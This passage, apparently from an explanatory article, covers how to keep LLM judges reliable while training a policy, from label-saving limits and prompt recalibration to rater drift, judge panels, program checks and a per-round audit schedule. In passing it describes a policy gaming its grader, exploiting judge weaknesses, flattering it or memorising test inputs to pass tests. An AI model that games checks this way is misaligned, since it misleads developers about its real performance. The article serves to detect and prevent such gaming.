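| Passes 50 wrong answers, fails 50 correct ones | 90% | 321 |
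| Fails 100 correct answers | 80% | 222 |

The judge in the middle row has exactly the right pass rate because its mistakes cancel out. It still reduces the number of labels the developer needs by only a fifth, because the developer needs labels to find out that the mistakes cancel out.

In tests on a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark and on chatbot comparisons, the saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor-of-two limit still held when the judge graded models at its own level.

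The limit on how many human labels a judge can replace depends on how many mistakes it makes compared with the policy. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy could in principle cut the human labels needed to an eighth. A gap that large is possible when checking is much easier than answering, or when the policy is still weak. As the policy catches up with a frozen judge, human labels become harder to replace.

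Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which uncorrected scores fall as the policy improves. For example, a judge might mark answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. An early policy gets those 80 questions right and 5 more. It agrees with the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong, so the judge gives it 95%. A later policy gets the same 80 right and 15 more, but the judge gives it only 85%, because the policy loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

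Correcting the judge's average score improves the developer's chart but not the training. Subtracting 0.8 from every score leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged, so the policy keeps learning whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### Recalibrating the judge's prompt

When agreement with human labels falls, the developer can retrain the judge, ideally on the pooled labels from all rounds, or rewrite its prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated rewriting in *PromptOps*. Their judges graded streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias. At six scheduled points, a program used the latest human ratings to improve the judge's prompt. Some versions of the program rewrote the rubric, others chose scored examples for the prompt, and others added both rules and examples.

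The researchers then abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations after the 214th. The table shows the judges' average error on one of three types of stream, and how it compares with that of the original prompt without updates.

| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.66 (12% higher) | 0.52 (25% lower) |
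| GPT-5.4-nano, rules and examples, then new rubric | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.61 (7% lower) | 0.46 (34% lower) |
| Gemma 4, rules and examples | 0.35 (59% lower) | 0.58 (31% lower) | 0.47 (51% lower) |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 0.56 (40% lower) | 0.53 (40% lower) | 0.54 (32% lower) |

By the end, all twelve combinations of judge and method beat the original prompt again, but most by a smaller margin than before the change. Earlier recalibrations seem to have hurt the GPT judges. The original prompt's error, inferred from the percentages, fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.6 when the updated prompts' errors rose. The updates had fitted the judge to the early conversations. Scored examples made the Gemma judge less accurate at first but much steadier.

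Recalibration can also temporarily increase a judge's error. On another type of stream, the GPT judge with a rewritten rubric had an error of 1.10 after the change. Its error rose to 1.33 after the next scheduled update, more than twice the original prompt's, and fell to 0.44 only after the last update. A likely reason is that the program tested new prompts on the previous batch of ratings. At the first update after the change, all the ratings in that batch were from before the change, and even by the last update only half were from after it. A developer should therefore test a revised prompt on some of the newest labels, without using those labels to rewrite it.

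The timing of updates mattered too. In a small experiment with GPT-5.4-nano, the program updated the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4. For the rewritten rubric, overall error was 0.47 with this rule and 0.53 with the fixed schedule. For another method, it was 0.49 with the rule and 0.59 with the schedule. The gain came from updating more often, which uses more tokens. In a test without a sudden change, the rules-and-examples method for Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens, and a larger version used 26.3 million without being more accurate.

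Both experiments supplied a human rating immediately after every conversation. A developer with 200 labels per round would notice a problem later and have fewer labels to correct it with. The conversations also didn't come from a policy in training, so they didn't reflect any adaptation to the judge's mistakes. A policy that exploits the judge may find new weaknesses in each rewritten prompt.

### When the judge and the raters follow each other

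Recalibration assumes that the human ratings are a fixed target, and developers can easily break that assumption. Suppose a policy's outputs deserve a 7, the raters give them a 7 and the judge gives them an 8. To save time, the developer starts showing raters the judge's score, and the raters' average rises to 7.5. The developer then recalibrates the judge to match. The gap between the judge and the raters has fallen from 1.0 to zero, so the judge looks perfect on the label test, but the judge and the raters now both score the outputs half a point too high.

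If the raters become more lenient for reasons of their own and the judge follows them, the two will still agree, so measuring their agreement won't reveal the shift. The developer can detect it by having the raters regrade some old outputs without seeing the original scores, or by bringing in people who have never worked with the judge. Labels used to recalibrate the judge also shouldn't be used to test it, so the developer should set aside some labels for testing in each round.

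A judge's standard is harder to keep fixed when only a few people rate the examples used to align it. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends aligning a new judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. That is a reasonable start, but agreement on 36 of 40 examples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Its companion page, *Build an expert judge*, warns that a judge aligned to one expert will inherit that person's biases. If the expert's taste changes over ten rounds and the developer keeps recalibrating, the judge's standard will change too. Adding a second expert at least shows where the two disagree.

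AI judges can also come to share a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small network to move ten judges' ratings closer to their consensus, without human labels. On a test set of 100 prompts, this reduced disagreement between the judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. It worked because the judges' biases differed, with some overrating their own answers and others underrating them. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method may strengthen it. The method can also make a judge less accurate if that judge was right to disagree.

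*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that several near-copies don't outvote the rest. This helps when a panel contains three models from one family. It can't correct a mistake that every judge makes, and correlation alone doesn't show whether two judges share a bias or are both accurate.

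### Where a program can replace the judge

A program that runs a set of tests gives the same answer to the same input in every round, so it can't become more lenient. For some tasks, checks like this can replace the judge's opinion entirely. Tests can show whether code produces the required output, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and timing can show whether a new algorithm is faster. A forecast can be compared with what happened, although the outcome may come too late to use in training.

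*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for such checks in AI agents that improve themselves, but its own data show their limits. The study needed code-quality scores for 54 directories, and passing tests isn't enough to establish quality. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the paper's figures for the judge's accuracy therefore measure agreement with another model.

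Even a fixed grading program can reward the wrong thing. A policy may learn to recognise the test inputs and return the expected results without solving the problem, which raises its pass rate just as flattery raises a judge's score. Tests that the policy never trains on make this less likely. A proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, but only a reader who understands the question can decide whether the formal statement matches it.

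For open-ended writing, programs can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source, that a link works and that a summary is under 200 words, but clarity and tact remain matters of judgement. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks instead of relying only on the text supplied to them. Such a judge might run the code or look up a source before grading. The results of those checks are steadier than an opinion, but the judge still decides what to check and how much each result should count.

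The developer should report checked results separately from the judge's scores. Averaging the two can make a rise in the judge's scores look like a rise in tested performance.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing AI judges. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), the guidance is to grade the same outputs repeatedly to see whether the scores are stable, compare the judge with human experts, and use more than one judge.

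Repeated grading shows whether a rubric is too vague to apply consistently, but only an anchor test shows whether the judge has changed since the first round.

Google recommends comparing a judge with experts using measures that correct for agreement by chance. This correction matters more as a policy improves. Suppose a judge passes every good output and four-fifths of the bad ones. If half of the outputs are good, it agrees with the experts 60% of the time. If 90% are good, it agrees 92% of the time, although it still misses four-fifths of the bad outputs. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, rises only from 0.20 to 0.31. Norman (2026) found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement for 21 judges on a set of chatbot comparisons. A developer should also track the share of bad outputs the judge catches, since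 kappa depends on how common bad outputs are.

One recommendation is to use a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Google also suggests running at least two models and watching for disagreement, which can reveal a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. This works when only one judge changes, but not when both make the same mistake.

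### A schedule for one round

The measures complement one another, because references and programs are cheap enough to use on every output and human labels are reliable enough to check them. A developer could combine the measures in each round as follows. The numbers below suit a ten-point scale and would need adjusting for the task.

1. Before training, fix the judge's version, prompt, rubric and scored examples, and the software that reads its scores. Regrade the anchor set and a set of severe failures like the one that Rohlfs and colleagues used. If the grades have shifted, find the cause before going on.
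2. Train the policy. The training criteria may get harder, but keep them separate from the criteria that measure progress.
3. Have the new policy answer a fixed set of test prompts that it never trains on, plus a large sample of ordinary ones. Run every check that a program can do.
4. Have the judge score each output in its own prompt, without earlier drafts or scores. In separate prompts, have it compare the test answers with the stored reference and with the previous round's answers, in both orders.
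5. Ask people to grade 200 ordinary outputs chosen at random, 50 of the highest-scoring ones and 50 from earlier rounds. Mix them together and hide the round and the judge's scores.
6. Use the 200 random outputs to correct the judge's average, the top 50 to look for features that it overrates, and the 50 old ones to see whether the raters have shifted.
7. If the policy now beats the reference more than about 80% of the time, choose a stronger one and use both in the next round.
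8. If the judge needs recalibrating, do it between rounds, using only some of the labels. Test it on the rest, then have the old and new versions grade the same anchors and the same new outputs.

The human labels are the main cost. At ten minutes each, 300 labels take 50 hours per round. A developer who can't afford that could use the full schedule every third round and rely on the program checks, the anchors and a smaller sample in between. The risk is that the policy learns to exploit the judge and training continues for two rounds before the next full check.

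Suppose the judge's average rises from 7.9 to 8.4 in one round, while the corrected estimate rises from 7.5 to 7.6. With 200 random labels in each round, that change of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the policy may not have improved. A higher win rate against the reference wouldn't prove that it had, because the same judge picks the winners. If the anchor grades and the raters' scores for the old outputs haven't changed, most of the rise in the judge's average is probably due to growing judge error. The developer should then read the 50 highest-scoring outputs to find what the judge is overrating, and correct that before training the policy further.
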